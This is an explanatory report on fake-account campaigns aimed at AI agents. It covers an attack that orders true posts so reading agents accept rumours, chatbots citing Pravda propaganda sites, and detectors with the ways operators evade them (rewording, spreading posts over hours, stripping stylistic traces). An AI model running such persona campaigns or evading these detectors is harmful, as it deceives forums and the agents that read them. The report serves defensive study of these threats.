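An operator can also make a claim look independently confirmed without any of its accounts stating it. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind, and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests it in more detail. Three agents prepare the material. A "Writer" selects true reports about a news event and drafts an account that makes a chosen rumour seem plausible. An "Editor" cuts the draft into short posts and orders them, with suggestive details close together and clarifications late. A "Director" checks each post against the records and sends back drafts that don't suggest the rumour strongly enough. Separate fake accounts then publish the posts.

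A reading agent first describes what the posts show, without knowing the rumour, and then judges whether the posts support it. In one case about a siege at a Sydney café, some posts described hostages at the windows and another mentioned a count of 13 people. The agent accepted that there were 13 hostages, explaining, "Multiple sources indicate 13 hostages", although no post had linked the number to the hostages.

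Hu and colleagues tested the attack on 14 models, using 1,090 rumours from six real events, and 12 of the models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. The arrangement of the posts mattered a good deal. For rumours about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, the full procedure succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 26.8% when a single agent prepared the posts from one prompt.

Asking more agents did not solve the problem. A majority vote of five agents accepted between 59.6% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge that read the posts and all five agents' reasoning still accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. The five agents had read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence, as with Bara's sixteen readings of one memo.

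Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false and may have been true, so these figures measure how often agents accepted a claim without good evidence. The models were also small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a set of nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin claims. The network published 6.3 million articles in 2025, repeating 115 false claims, according to *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, an audit by Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) for the ratings company NewsGuard. A chatbot that searches the web can come across these articles just as the new agent came across the three pages about version 5.

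One false claim, that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had come to France for medical treatment and stayed illegally, began with a fake video bearing the logo of the French magazine *Le Point*. A Pravda site repeated the claim as the magazine's reporting. Claude then cited the Pravda site and told users that *Le Point* had reported the claim, apparently without checking the magazine's own website.

In another case, Claude confirmed the claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying while trying to cross the Tisza river to avoid the draft. It cited a Pravda site and a 2024 article by the Russian state outlet RT, which put the deaths at 45 in total. The RT link made the claim look better supported, even though the article contradicted it.

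These cases don't show how often chatbots repeat such claims. In April 2026, Marchl and colleagues asked Claude 20 typical questions about pro-Kremlin falsehoods and got false answers to three. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a rate above 28% across 11 chatbots in January, based on ten false claims on various news topics. With so few claims, one or two difficult ones can noticeably change the result.

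The latest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), is much larger. It collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 automatically generated questions. Even when the questions were about Kremlin narratives, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often. Greene and Shapiro conclude that earlier tests overstated the problem.

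Other tests from 2026 suggest that how often a chatbot repeats a falsehood depends heavily on what else it can find. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots, which debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR also cites a working paper that found more errors on topics with many dubious sources and few reliable ones.

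GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from pro-Kremlin sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Most forum claims concern equally obscure topics. No newspaper will check whether version 5 of a backup program deletes old archives, so the company's pages might be the only ones an agent finds.

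### Recording where claims came from

Hu and colleagues recommend that systems that pass summaries between agents keep a record of which posts support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. In the backup program example, the summary would link to the five posts, the saved note to the summary, and the help page to the note. The new agent could then follow all three search results back to one thread.

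Such a record restores the source information that honest agents lost, but it doesn't show that the company runs all five personas. Each persona describes its own supposed experience, so tracing the claim back leads to five apparent witnesses.

The links also need checking. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, and a further 31% used them without mentioning where they came from.

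Tracing a claim to its source makes agents more careful but not necessarily more accurate. Yan and colleagues added three observers to the groups that included a liar. Observers who only read the finished discussion reached a false majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but they found the truth about equally often (32 runs and 31). When the observers joined the discussion, they often went back to the original testimonies, and false majorities in the whole group fell by 90%. Correct majorities fell too. The original testimonies came from one honest witness and one liar, and nothing in the record showed which one was lying.

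### Signatures and merged reports

A digital signature lets a publisher mark a text with a secret key so that anyone can check who published it and whether it has changed. Signed articles and videos would expose the fake *Le Point* report if readers expected a signature and noticed that it was missing. But a signature covers only the exact text, so a paraphrase or summary needs a link to the signed original. A signature also doesn't show that the text is true or that different keys belong to different people, so the backup company could sign each of the five complaints with a different key.

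A forum can avoid overcounting by merging reports that share an origin. If it discovers that the five complaints have one author, it can count them as one report and reduce their combined weight from 243 to 3. But if five real customers lost their files and the forum merges their complaints by mistake, it discards strong evidence. An attacker could provoke this mistake by posting close copies of genuine complaints. When the forum is unsure, it would do better to use an estimate of q in the formula above than to count the complaints as either one report or five.

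Merging doesn't help against an arrangement of true fragments, because each fragment can have a separate and genuine source. Hu and colleagues built a "Grounded Monitor" for this case, which uses a model to label whether each post would establish the claim if accurate or only make it plausible. If the posts strongly promote a claim but none would establish it, the monitor warns the reading agent, which may then answer "uncertain". The monitor flagged 91.1% of the attacks and only 4.4% of ordinary reports in date order.

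In tests on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, the monitor raised the agents' accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. But an agent that rejected every claim would have been right 66% of the time on this set. With the monitor, the four models were right 68.3% to 76.8% of the time when the events had invented names, and less often when they had their real names. Part of the gain may therefore come from accepting fewer claims, whether true or false. For only 38.8% of the true claims did the monitor find a post that would establish the claim if accurate, since it doesn't combine several posts into one argument. It also has no defence against a plain lie, because a post that states a false claim outright would establish it if accurate.

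### Checking outside the forum

The surest way to check the claim about version 5 is to install it and open a copy of an old archive. The result doesn't depend on how many accounts have complained, so the company can't change it by posting more.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested outside verification in groups of six agents that exchanged answers to general-knowledge questions for five rounds. Jamshidi also reduced the influence of unreliable agents and isolated the worst of them. Together, these measures cut the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. They also lowered the reproduction number, an epidemiological term for how many new cases each case causes, from 1.08 to 0.81. A false claim dies out when this number is below 1. However, general-knowledge questions are a favourable test of verification because good reference material exists for them.

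Searching the web is a weaker check, because an attacker can fabricate the sources too. NewsGuard reported that Microsoft's Copilot, when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, supported a false figure with an article from AmigoNews.net. The site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites. When NPR tested a similar question, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited them. Checking where a figure came from, as ChatGPT did, is more useful than counting the pages that repeat it.

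A useful check therefore has to consult something the attacker can't change, such as the program itself, an official register or the website of the organisation that supposedly made the statement. A record of sources can help an agent find the right place to look, which for the *Le Point* claim was the magazine's site.

Agents can't check some claims. If the five personas say that the rival company is secretly planning to shut down, an agent can't run a test, and a denial from the company would prove little. The agent can still store the claim as an unconfirmed report, keep the links to the thread, and give the five posts little more weight than one. This prevents the agent from later recalling the claim as a fact, but it also means treating an honest employee's warning the same way.

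## Can fake accounts be caught by their writing and behaviour?

To estimate how likely it is that one operator wrote several matching posts, a forum can look at how the accounts write, what record each one leaves, and what several of them do together.

### Writing style

Stylometry measures writing habits. A stylometric detector turns each author's texts into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used features such as average word and sentence length, the share of words that appear only once, the amount of punctuation, and how often common words like "the" occur. People rarely notice these habits in their own writing, but the numbers vary from one text to the next, so a detector needs a lot of text to get a stable profile.

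Wikipedia's editors often leave very little text to analyse. Volunteers investigate sockpuppets by hand, with one editor making the case and an administrator deciding it. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, built a program to support them, using the short notes that editors attach to their changes. For each investigation, they trained the program on the busiest account in a sockpuppet group, then tested whether it could distinguish notes by the group's other accounts from notes by uninvolved editors.

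To cope with so few samples, Raszewski and De Kock used meta-learning. They trained on 12,194 past investigations to find a starting point from which a model could adapt quickly to a new suspect. On 1,355 other investigations, this raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.79. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. About 31% of the notes the model flagged came from innocent editors, and Raszewski and De Kock say it can't replace human investigations. Two earlier Wikipedia detectors reported better results, but they were trained on several accounts from each group, so their training data already included any attempts at disguise.

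### Account history

Another kind of detector ignores the text and looks at the account's record. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained one on 2,432 older Twitter accounts. It used 24 features, such as how fast an account had gained followers and whether it still had the default profile. The detector reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.83 for one that read the accounts' texts. When Katyal edited the bots' posts to contain about as many links and hashtags as people's posts, the text detector got worse and the history detector did not. (It could hardly have done so, since editing a post doesn't change the age of the account.)

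An operator can't quickly create an account with a long history, but it can buy one. The bot accounts in Katyal's data were almost four years old on average, compared with more than six and a half years for the human accounts. Verification badges also made the task easier: 46% of the human accounts had one, compared with 1% of the bots, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise prominent people.

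This problem is common in bot research. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) found that very simple rules did almost as well as the best detectors on most collections of Twitter bots, and that detectors trained on some collections did poorly on others. Account age is also of little use on a new site like Moltbook, where no account can be even a year old.

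### Accounts that act together

Fake accounts can be easier to detect in pairs than individually. Kumar and colleagues labelled accounts in their comment communities as sockpuppets if they had posted from the same internet address, in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other, at least three times. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, distinguished pairs of sockpuppets from pairs of ordinary users with an AUC of 0.90, but its AUC was only 0.68 for single accounts. The differences in style were tiny. For example, "I" and similar words made up 7.6% of sockpuppets' words and 7.4% of other people's. The result for pairs probably overstates how well the method works, because the labels covered only accounts that had posted together.

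To find larger groups, researchers build a similarity network. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to measure the similarity in activity between each pair of accounts, link the pairs, remove the weak links, and look for clusters in the remaining network.

The measure has to allow for how much each account posts. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) divides the number of matching posts between two accounts by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of original posts. Two personas with 36 posts each and 12 matches score 12/36, or 0.33, while two news accounts with 2,500 posts each and 100 matches score only 0.04. An account's total score is the sum of its five highest pair scores.

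A high similarity score has to be compared with the scores chance would produce. One study that Di Marco and colleagues draw on kept the most similar 1% of pairs, a cutoff that would select some pairs even if all the accounts were unrelated. A common way to estimate the chance level is to shuffle the account names among the posts, as Murtuza did with the edits on the German wiki. Accounts that are more similar than chance would explain may still belong to honest people reacting to the same event, so Di Marco and colleagues call them "coordinated" and reserve "inauthentic" for cases with evidence of deception.

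### Detectors against language model personas

Early accounts run by language models escaped the older detectors. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Botometer, a widely used detector that weighs more than 1,000 features, scored these accounts close to zero, as it does humans. AI-text detectors couldn't distinguish them from people either. Yang and Menczer found them because some had accidentally posted messages that gave them away. The accounts also replied to and re-shared one another so often that a coordination detector could have found them.

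In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) made a harder test by adding 1,000 simulated bots, which ran on GPT-4o mini, to data from 1,907 real Reddit users. They trained and tested the same detectors on this mixture and on TwiBot-20, a collection of real Twitter accounts that includes older bots. The table gives the share of accounts that four of the detectors classified correctly.

| What the detector used | Older Twitter bots | Simulated model-driven bots |
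|---|---|---|
| Text | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Text and profile | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Profile and activity | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Text, profile and links between accounts | 86.8% | 89.9% |

Calling every account human would have been right about 66% of the time in the test with simulated bots, so the first two detectors had learned almost nothing useful. The last detector benefited from a quirk of the simulation, in which no human ever replied to a bot because the humans' posts came from an archive. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its bots more human-like networks of followers, and detectors of this type lost much of their advantage.

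*TeleTwin* is the most informative recent test because it hid fake campaigns among real accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected a million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram, mostly from channels that discuss world politics and the wars in the Middle East. They then added groups of five to twenty fake channels and used an open model to write the posts. Each fake channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with up to four that pushed an invented story. The table shows the AUC of five detectors before and after the campaign changed its behaviour.

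| What the detector looked for | Campaign that suits it | AUC | Change by the operator | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reword each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Drop the link | no better than chance |
| Posts in the same two minutes | All posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Avoid distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
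| Similar meaning | Four story posts a day | 1.00 | One vague story post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can make the first three changes with almost no effort. The detector for similar meaning was much harder to evade. It recognised rewordings and even translations between English and Russian, because it compared numerical representations of the posts' meanings.

Posting less often was the best way to hide from the detector. Although its AUC was 0.94, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, only one of ten fake channels that each pushed the story once a day. When each fake channel also told the story in its own voice, the analyst would usually have found none.

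With the threshold low enough to catch 80% of the channels in that last campaign, the detector also flagged 16.6% of the honest ones. These were mainly channels that relay the same sources as their neighbours. It flagged 29% of the channels that collect news and open-source intelligence, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels. Some of these groups were small. All the fake channels were also new, whereas a real operator might use older accounts.

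### Models that match authors

Defenders can also use language models. Zhang and Zhang gave GPT-4.1 the measured style features of news articles and asked whether the same person had written them. In a test where a suspect had written half of the articles, the model's F1 score was 0.83 with 500 earlier articles by the suspect and 0.67 with ten. F1 combines the share of true cases that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Without a suspect, the system had to search a large database of authors, and its first guess was right only 7.8% of the time.

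A forum would have less text to analyse. A persona that posts once a day has written 30 posts after a month, most of them much shorter than a news article. The operator may also have given each persona a different style, as Wilson and colleagues did with their Gemini agents.

An author can use the same analysis to learn what to hide. Zhang and Zhang's program listed the habits that had identified the author and had the model rewrite the article without them. The F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.56, close to guessing, while an ordinary paraphrase lowered it only to 0.76. An operator can repeat this on a private copy of the detector until a post passes, and only the finished post reaches the forum.

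Asking a model directly whether an account is a bot has worked less well. In La Gatta and colleagues' *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), a prompted model correctly classified 66.9% of the accounts in TwiBot-20, compared with 74.6% for a conventional trained classifier. The prompt made a large difference when Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge accounts by their text. It was right 39% of the time without examples and 71% with five.

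Detectors of this kind also read text that the attacker controls. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein, 2026) presents two attacks that cut these detectors' accuracy by up to 48%. A combination of several models kept 86% accuracy under attack. *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) also found that a combination held up better. When a language model rewrote the bots' accounts, a group of model-based detectors lost 2.3% of its accuracy on average, while two conventional detectors lost 7.7% and 10.9%. Better models will help both sides, but the attacker has the easier job because it can choose what to reveal.

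### Does a shared base model leave a trace?

An operator's personas may differ in style but still share habits from their base model. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found some evidence of this when they used Qwen2.5-72B to simulate 100 channels for a synthetic version of their Telegram data. For each one, they gave the model a real channel's description and example posts to imitate. A simple classifier still told the imitations from the real posts with an AUC of 0.96.

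Subject matter explains part of this difference, because the model wrote about the Gaza and Iran conflicts roughly twice as often as the real channels did. Real posts also change over time, and the classifier could separate reused older posts from newer ones with an AUC of about 0.66. But much of the remaining gap is probably due to the model's style, which it kept despite instructions to stay in character.

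A trace like this could reveal an account's base model, but many operators may use the same one. Suppose all of an attacker's accounts run on model P, and the forum can tell which accounts run on P. If 60% of honest agents also run on P, finding that an account does multiplies the odds that it is fake by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If only 1% of honest agents ran on P, it would multiply the odds by 100. An attacker can therefore make the trace nearly useless by choosing a popular model.

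Detection can fail when everyone uses the same model. Antonakaki and Ioannidis added fake channels to the simulation, with posts written by the same Qwen model that the honest channels used, and none of the five detectors worked. The detector for similar meaning had found the same kind of campaign perfectly among real channels, but in the simulation its AUC was about 0.6. To catch 80% of the fake channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 honest ones.

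The main reason was that the honest channels already looked like a campaign. Their typical coordination score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 in the real data, because one model was reacting to the same news in every channel. The fake channels also published more cover posts than in the earlier test, which made them harder to find. A real forum with several base models and more varied instructions would probably be less uniform, but it would still have this problem to some degree.

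In the runs where honest channels could see the fake posts, between 10 and 15 of them believed the story and repeated it in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these channels too. A forum that banned every account with similar views and wording would punish the campaign's victims along with its members.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a site has one million accounts, 1% of them fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the honest accounts. It would flag 9,500 fake accounts and 19,800 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be honest.

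| | Fake | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged accounts | 9,500 | 19,800 |

The detector flags 29,300 accounts, of which 9,500 are fake, so its precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) is about 32%. If the site banned every flagged account, it would ban about two honest members for each fake one. To reach 90% precision while still catching 95% of the fakes, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of the honest accounts.

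A detector's alarms are right more often in research data than they would be on most sites, because research data contain a far larger share of fake accounts. Bots made up 43% of the accounts in Katyal's data, and 93% of the accounts flagged by the history detector were bots. With the same error rates on a site where 1% of accounts are bots, only about 15% of flagged accounts would be bots.

Pairs of accounts run by the same operator are even rarer than fake accounts. A forum with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible pairs, and an operator with ten accounts controls both accounts in only 45 of them. A detector that catches 95% of these pairs and wrongly flags 2% of the others would find 43 of the operator's pairs and flag almost 10,000 innocent ones.

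A second test can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the million-account site runs another test, with the same error rates, on the accounts it has flagged. If the two tests' errors are independent, 9,025 fakes and 396 honest accounts remain, and precision rises to 96%. But honest agents that share a model and a schedule could easily fail a test of style and a test of timing for the same reason. If every honest account that failed the first test also failed the second, precision would stay at about 31%.

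For these reasons, an alarm is better grounds for investigating an account than for banning it. Raszewski and De Kock suggest using their program to start an investigation or add evidence to one.

### A test that could only find coordination

Shuffling names is meant to guard against false alarms, but a small mistake can make the test useless. In the first analysis of the German wiki, Murtuza made the mistake of comparing only pairs of edits by different names.

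For example, Ann makes the first two edits to a page and Ben makes the third. Two of the three pairs of edits have different authors. The faulty program keeps only those two pairs, then shuffles the names across the three edits. If Ben's name lands on the first or second edit, one of the kept pairs has Ann on both sides, and the count of pairs with different authors falls to one. If his name stays on the third edit, the count is still two. No shuffle can exceed the real count, whatever Ann and Ben were doing.

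Shuffles often tie with the real count on a page this small, but a tie is practically impossible with more than two million pairs, and none of Murtuza's 2,000 shuffles produced one. The resulting p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could explain a result, was 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. That is the lowest value a test with 2,000 shuffles can give, and almost any large log would have produced it.

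The remedy is to choose the pairs by page and time before looking at the names. Murtuza also recommends testing in both directions, because a result far from chance can mean that accounts mix less than expected, as it did on the wiki. Busy pages also need care, because nearly every visitor edits them and we can learn little about two accounts from their meeting there. Including eight general pages, such as the front page, would have given Murtuza about twenty times as many pairs and raised the share of pairs by different names from 89% to 95%.

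### Agents on the same timer

A correctly built test can still mislead if it compares agents with people who post at random times. Suppose two unconnected agents use Moltbook's default 30-minute timer and post on every visit, so each posts 48 times a day, and a detector divides the day into 720 two-minute slots.

Two agents that each post every 30 minutes have a 1 in 15 chance of sharing all 48 of their daily posting slots, because a 30-minute cycle contains only 15 two-minute slots. If they posted at random times, they would share only about three slots a day (48 × 48/720). In a forum of 1,000 agents that post every 30 minutes, about 33,000 pairs would look perfectly synchronised by chance. Many of these agents would also have fetched the same list of posts and commented on the same ones, and those with the same base model might well make similar remarks.

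Shuffling the names doesn't separate real coordination from matching timers, because it breaks up both. A fairer test would keep each agent's schedule intact, for example by comparing one account's Monday with another's Tuesday. Two honest agents with matching timers overlap as much across days as they do on the same day, so only the extra same-day overlap needs explaining. Some of it would come from popular posts that many agents answered at once. An operator could also leave its accounts on the default timer, which would make their timing look like everyone else's.

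## Can trust links between accounts expose the fakes?

An operator can choose what its accounts write and when they post, but not which honest members trust them. Some defences therefore ignore behaviour and examine the trust links between accounts, such as friendships on a social network. Fakes can link to one another freely, but a link between a fake and an honest account, called an attack edge, needs an honest member's agreement. A thousand fakes may therefore have only ten attack edges, however many links they have to one another.

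A random walk uses this bottleneck. It starts at an account known to be honest and moves from contact to contact at random. When attack edges are rare, a short walk will probably end at an honest account. A long walk will eventually cross an attack edge, so the methods below depend on stopping early.

### A network of seven accounts

SybilRank calculates where short random walks are likely to end. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues built it and tested it on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, as they describe in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. Staff check a few accounts by hand and give them all the trust. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its contacts. After roughly log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of contacts and ranks the accounts by the result.

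This procedure is equivalent to replacing each account's score, in every round, with the average of its contacts' scores from the previous round. Let T(u) be the trust of account u and d(u) its number of contacts, so its score is T(u)/d(u). The new trust of account v is the sum of T(u)/d(u) over its contacts, and dividing that sum by d(v) gives v's new score, which is the average of those contacts' old scores.

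In the network below, A, B, C and D are honest, and X, Y and Z are fakes. The only attack edge is between D and X. Staff have checked A and given it 108 units of trust. A has three contacts, so its starting score is 108 / 3 = 36.

| Account | Contacts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After very many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 36 | 0 | 11 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| B | A, C, D | 0 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 5.4 |
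| C | A, B, D | 0 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 5.4 |
| D | A, B, C, X | 0 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5.4 |
| X | D, Y, Z | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Y | X, Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Z | X, Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.4 |

After three rounds, the lowest score among the honest accounts is 6.7 and the highest among the fakes is 2. If the rounds continued, trust would keep flowing from D to X until all seven scores were equal.

Registering more fakes wouldn't help the operator much, because they would all share the trust that arrives through D. Extra links among the fakes don't help either. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, such links made SybilRank more accurate, though they made EigenTrust, an older ranking method, less accurate.

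### How many fakes one attack edge lets in

Two earlier systems worked without central staff. The first, *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008), lets each member of a peer-to-peer network decide whom to accept. Every account traces a random route through the network, and a member accepts a newcomer if their routes cross. Each account forwards routes by a fixed table that pairs every incoming link with one outgoing link, so two routes that pass along the same link in the same direction stay together from then on.

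As a result, all the fakes' routes through one attack edge merge and differ only in how many steps they have left. Accounts along the merged route register one identity for each number of remaining steps. In a network of a million members, routes are about 2,000 steps long, so each attack edge lets in about 2,000 fakes.

The routes are that long because honest routes have to cross one another. Two random samples of a thousand accounts from a million have a good chance of sharing a member, but two samples of ten almost certainly don't. But longer routes are also more likely to reach the fakes. With g attack edges and n accounts, a route of l steps from a random honest account crosses an attack edge with probability at most gl/n. For 100 attack edges in a network of a million accounts, this bound is 20% for a route of 2,000 steps and 0.1% for a route of ten.

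*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long route with many short ones. A member accepts a newcomer if the last link of one of its routes matches the last link of one of the newcomer's, and it limits how many newcomers it accepts through each link. The number of fakes accepted per attack edge grows in proportion to log n, compared with √n × log n for SybilGuard. In a million-member network that number is about ten, so an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges to outnumber the honest members, compared with 500 under SybilGuard.

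SybilRank's bound also grows with log n, but it limits the number of fakes that rank above honest accounts, and it holds only if the attack edges are placed at random.

All three guarantees require few attack edges and an honest part of the network connected well enough that a short walk can reach any part of it. Yu and colleagues tested the second condition on data from two social networks and a database of scientific co-authors, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Cao and colleagues cite later measurements in which some social networks needed longer walks than expected.

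### Why trust needs a starting point

In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that no method of scoring accounts without first choosing whom to trust can be safe from Sybil attacks, unless it ranks everybody equally. Their proof covers every reputation score that treats accounts symmetrically, meaning that the score depends only on the pattern of links and not on whose account is whose.

An attacker can defeat a symmetric scoring rule, one that depends only on the pattern of links, by copying the whole network. Suppose a forum's rule ranks Ann first and Mal last. Mal registers a duplicate of every account, including Ann's, and has the duplicates vouch for one another exactly as the originals do. The forum now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give the false Ann the same score as the real one. Mal then owns an account that ties for first place, and no honest member had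 to vouch for any of the copies.

If the forum computes scores outwards from the real Ann, the copy gets nothing, because no chain of vouches leads from her to it. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about SybilGuard, where the member doing the checking is honest and so "breaks symmetry". For the same reason, SybilRank's walks never make the random jumps used in PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages. Jumps to random accounts would give the fakes trust in every round.

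Cheng and Friedman also showed that scores computed from a chosen starting point can be Sybil-proof. For example, each vouch can carry one unit of trust, and an account's score can be the number of units that can reach it from Ann at once. If two honest members have vouched for Mal, all the trust that reaches Mal's fakes must pass through those two vouches, so none of the fakes can score above 2.

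But a thousand fakes could each score 2. Yu and colleagues point out that such defences stop a fake from scoring higher than its owner but don't limit how many fakes a system accepts. A forum that adds up its members' opinions needs that limit as well.

### Mistaking outsiders for fakes

A method that starts from one trusted account may only be finding the accounts closely linked to it. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) ran SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods on an artificial network with no fakes, made up of two groups of 256 accounts with only a few links between the groups. All four methods ranked the trusted account's group above the other, as though the other group's members were fakes.

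Viswanath and colleagues added fake accounts to eight real networks. The more sharply a network was divided into communities, the worse the methods did at detecting them, with a correlation of −0.81. In a network of graduate students on Facebook, an attacker who could place its links close to the trusted account got the fakes ranked above the honest students.

SybilRank reduces the first problem by starting from trusted accounts in many communities. At Tuenti, which had 11 million users, this required manually checking only about 100 accounts. Cao and colleagues inspected samples from the bottom of the ranking. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with 5% of the accounts that users reported. Above those 200,000, the share of fakes dropped to about half and then to a tenth, because fakes with many real friends ranked higher.

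Tuenti also suited the method. People could join only by invitation, so every fake started with a link to whoever had invited it, and many of the fakes were densely connected. Cao and colleagues left out very recent accounts because honest new users have few friends and so look like fakes. On a young site like Moltbook, the same rule would have excluded almost every account.

### Real fakes made real friends

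Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren, then China's largest social network, had banned. Between 70% and 80% had no link to another fake. The largest connected cluster contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to real users (attack edges), or about 155 attack edges per fake. The links among the fakes were mostly accidental, because the operators' software sent friend requests to popular users, some of whom were fakes that had become popular.

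SybilRank's accuracy declines even when fakes have few links to honest users. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulations, 5,000 fakes had 1,500 such links, called attack edges, to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users, or 0.3 per fake. SybilRank ranked a random honest user above a random fake only 70% of the time. If SybilLimit accepts ten fakes per attack edge, about 650 fakes as well connected as those on Renren would be enough to overwhelm it in a network of a million accounts.

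Suppose that in the seven-account network, X, Y and Z drop their links to one another and each befriends a different pair from B, C and D. By symmetry, B, C and D always have equal scores, so all accounts whose contacts come only from that group get the same average. These include A and the three fakes, so from the first round on, each fake has exactly the same score as A, the account that staff checked by hand.

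An experiment on Facebook found that such friendships are easy to get. In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts for eight weeks and sent 8,570 friend requests. Randomly chosen strangers accepted 19.3% of requests. The accounts then approached friends of their new friends, who accepted 54.6% of requests, and about 80% when they shared many friends with the account. The accounts made 3,055 friends, about 30 each. Facebook blocked 20 of the accounts, all after users had reported them as spam.

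Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that defences relying on such a network are ineffective. But SybilGuard was designed for strong relationships, such as those between relatives or colleagues, rather than casual online friendships. The two people in each link agree on a secret key directly, for example by phone, and each member keeps to a limit of perhaps 30 links. The studies of Renren and Facebook don't disprove SybilGuard's guarantee, because ordinary friend lists don't meet these conditions.

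### Learning from refusals

Refused friend requests can reveal fakes that accepted requests don't. On the social network Renren, people accepted 26% of the fakes' requests, compared with 79% of ordinary users' requests. Yang and colleagues built a simple rule from this acceptance rate, the number of requests an account sent, and how many of its friends were friends with one another. On a test set of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 ordinary users, the rule caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the ordinary users.

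Later systems used similar clues. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) added users' negative feedback to the link analysis. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a system for Facebook that uses whom a new account tries to befriend and how those people respond. The system reached an AUC above 0.9 on accounts that had sent only a few friend requests.

*Íntegro* (2015) predicts which honest users are likely to accept friend requests from fakes and gives their links less weight, so less trust reaches the fakes. According to Boshmaf (2016), this made detection at Tuenti up to ten times as precise as with SybilRank. The prediction only has to be better than chance, but the method depends on some honest users being more careful than others.

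### When agents hand out the links

Agents may be less selective than people about whom they follow. Wilson, Dang and colleagues published a routine for their Moltbook agents that had each agent follow any account it had upvoted several times. A persona can therefore earn an attack edge with a few posts that agents like, and a patient one can earn more because every visit is another chance to collect upvotes. If 1,000 personas each gained 100 honest followers, they would reach the 100,000 attack edges at which SybilLimit's guarantee fails in a network of a million.

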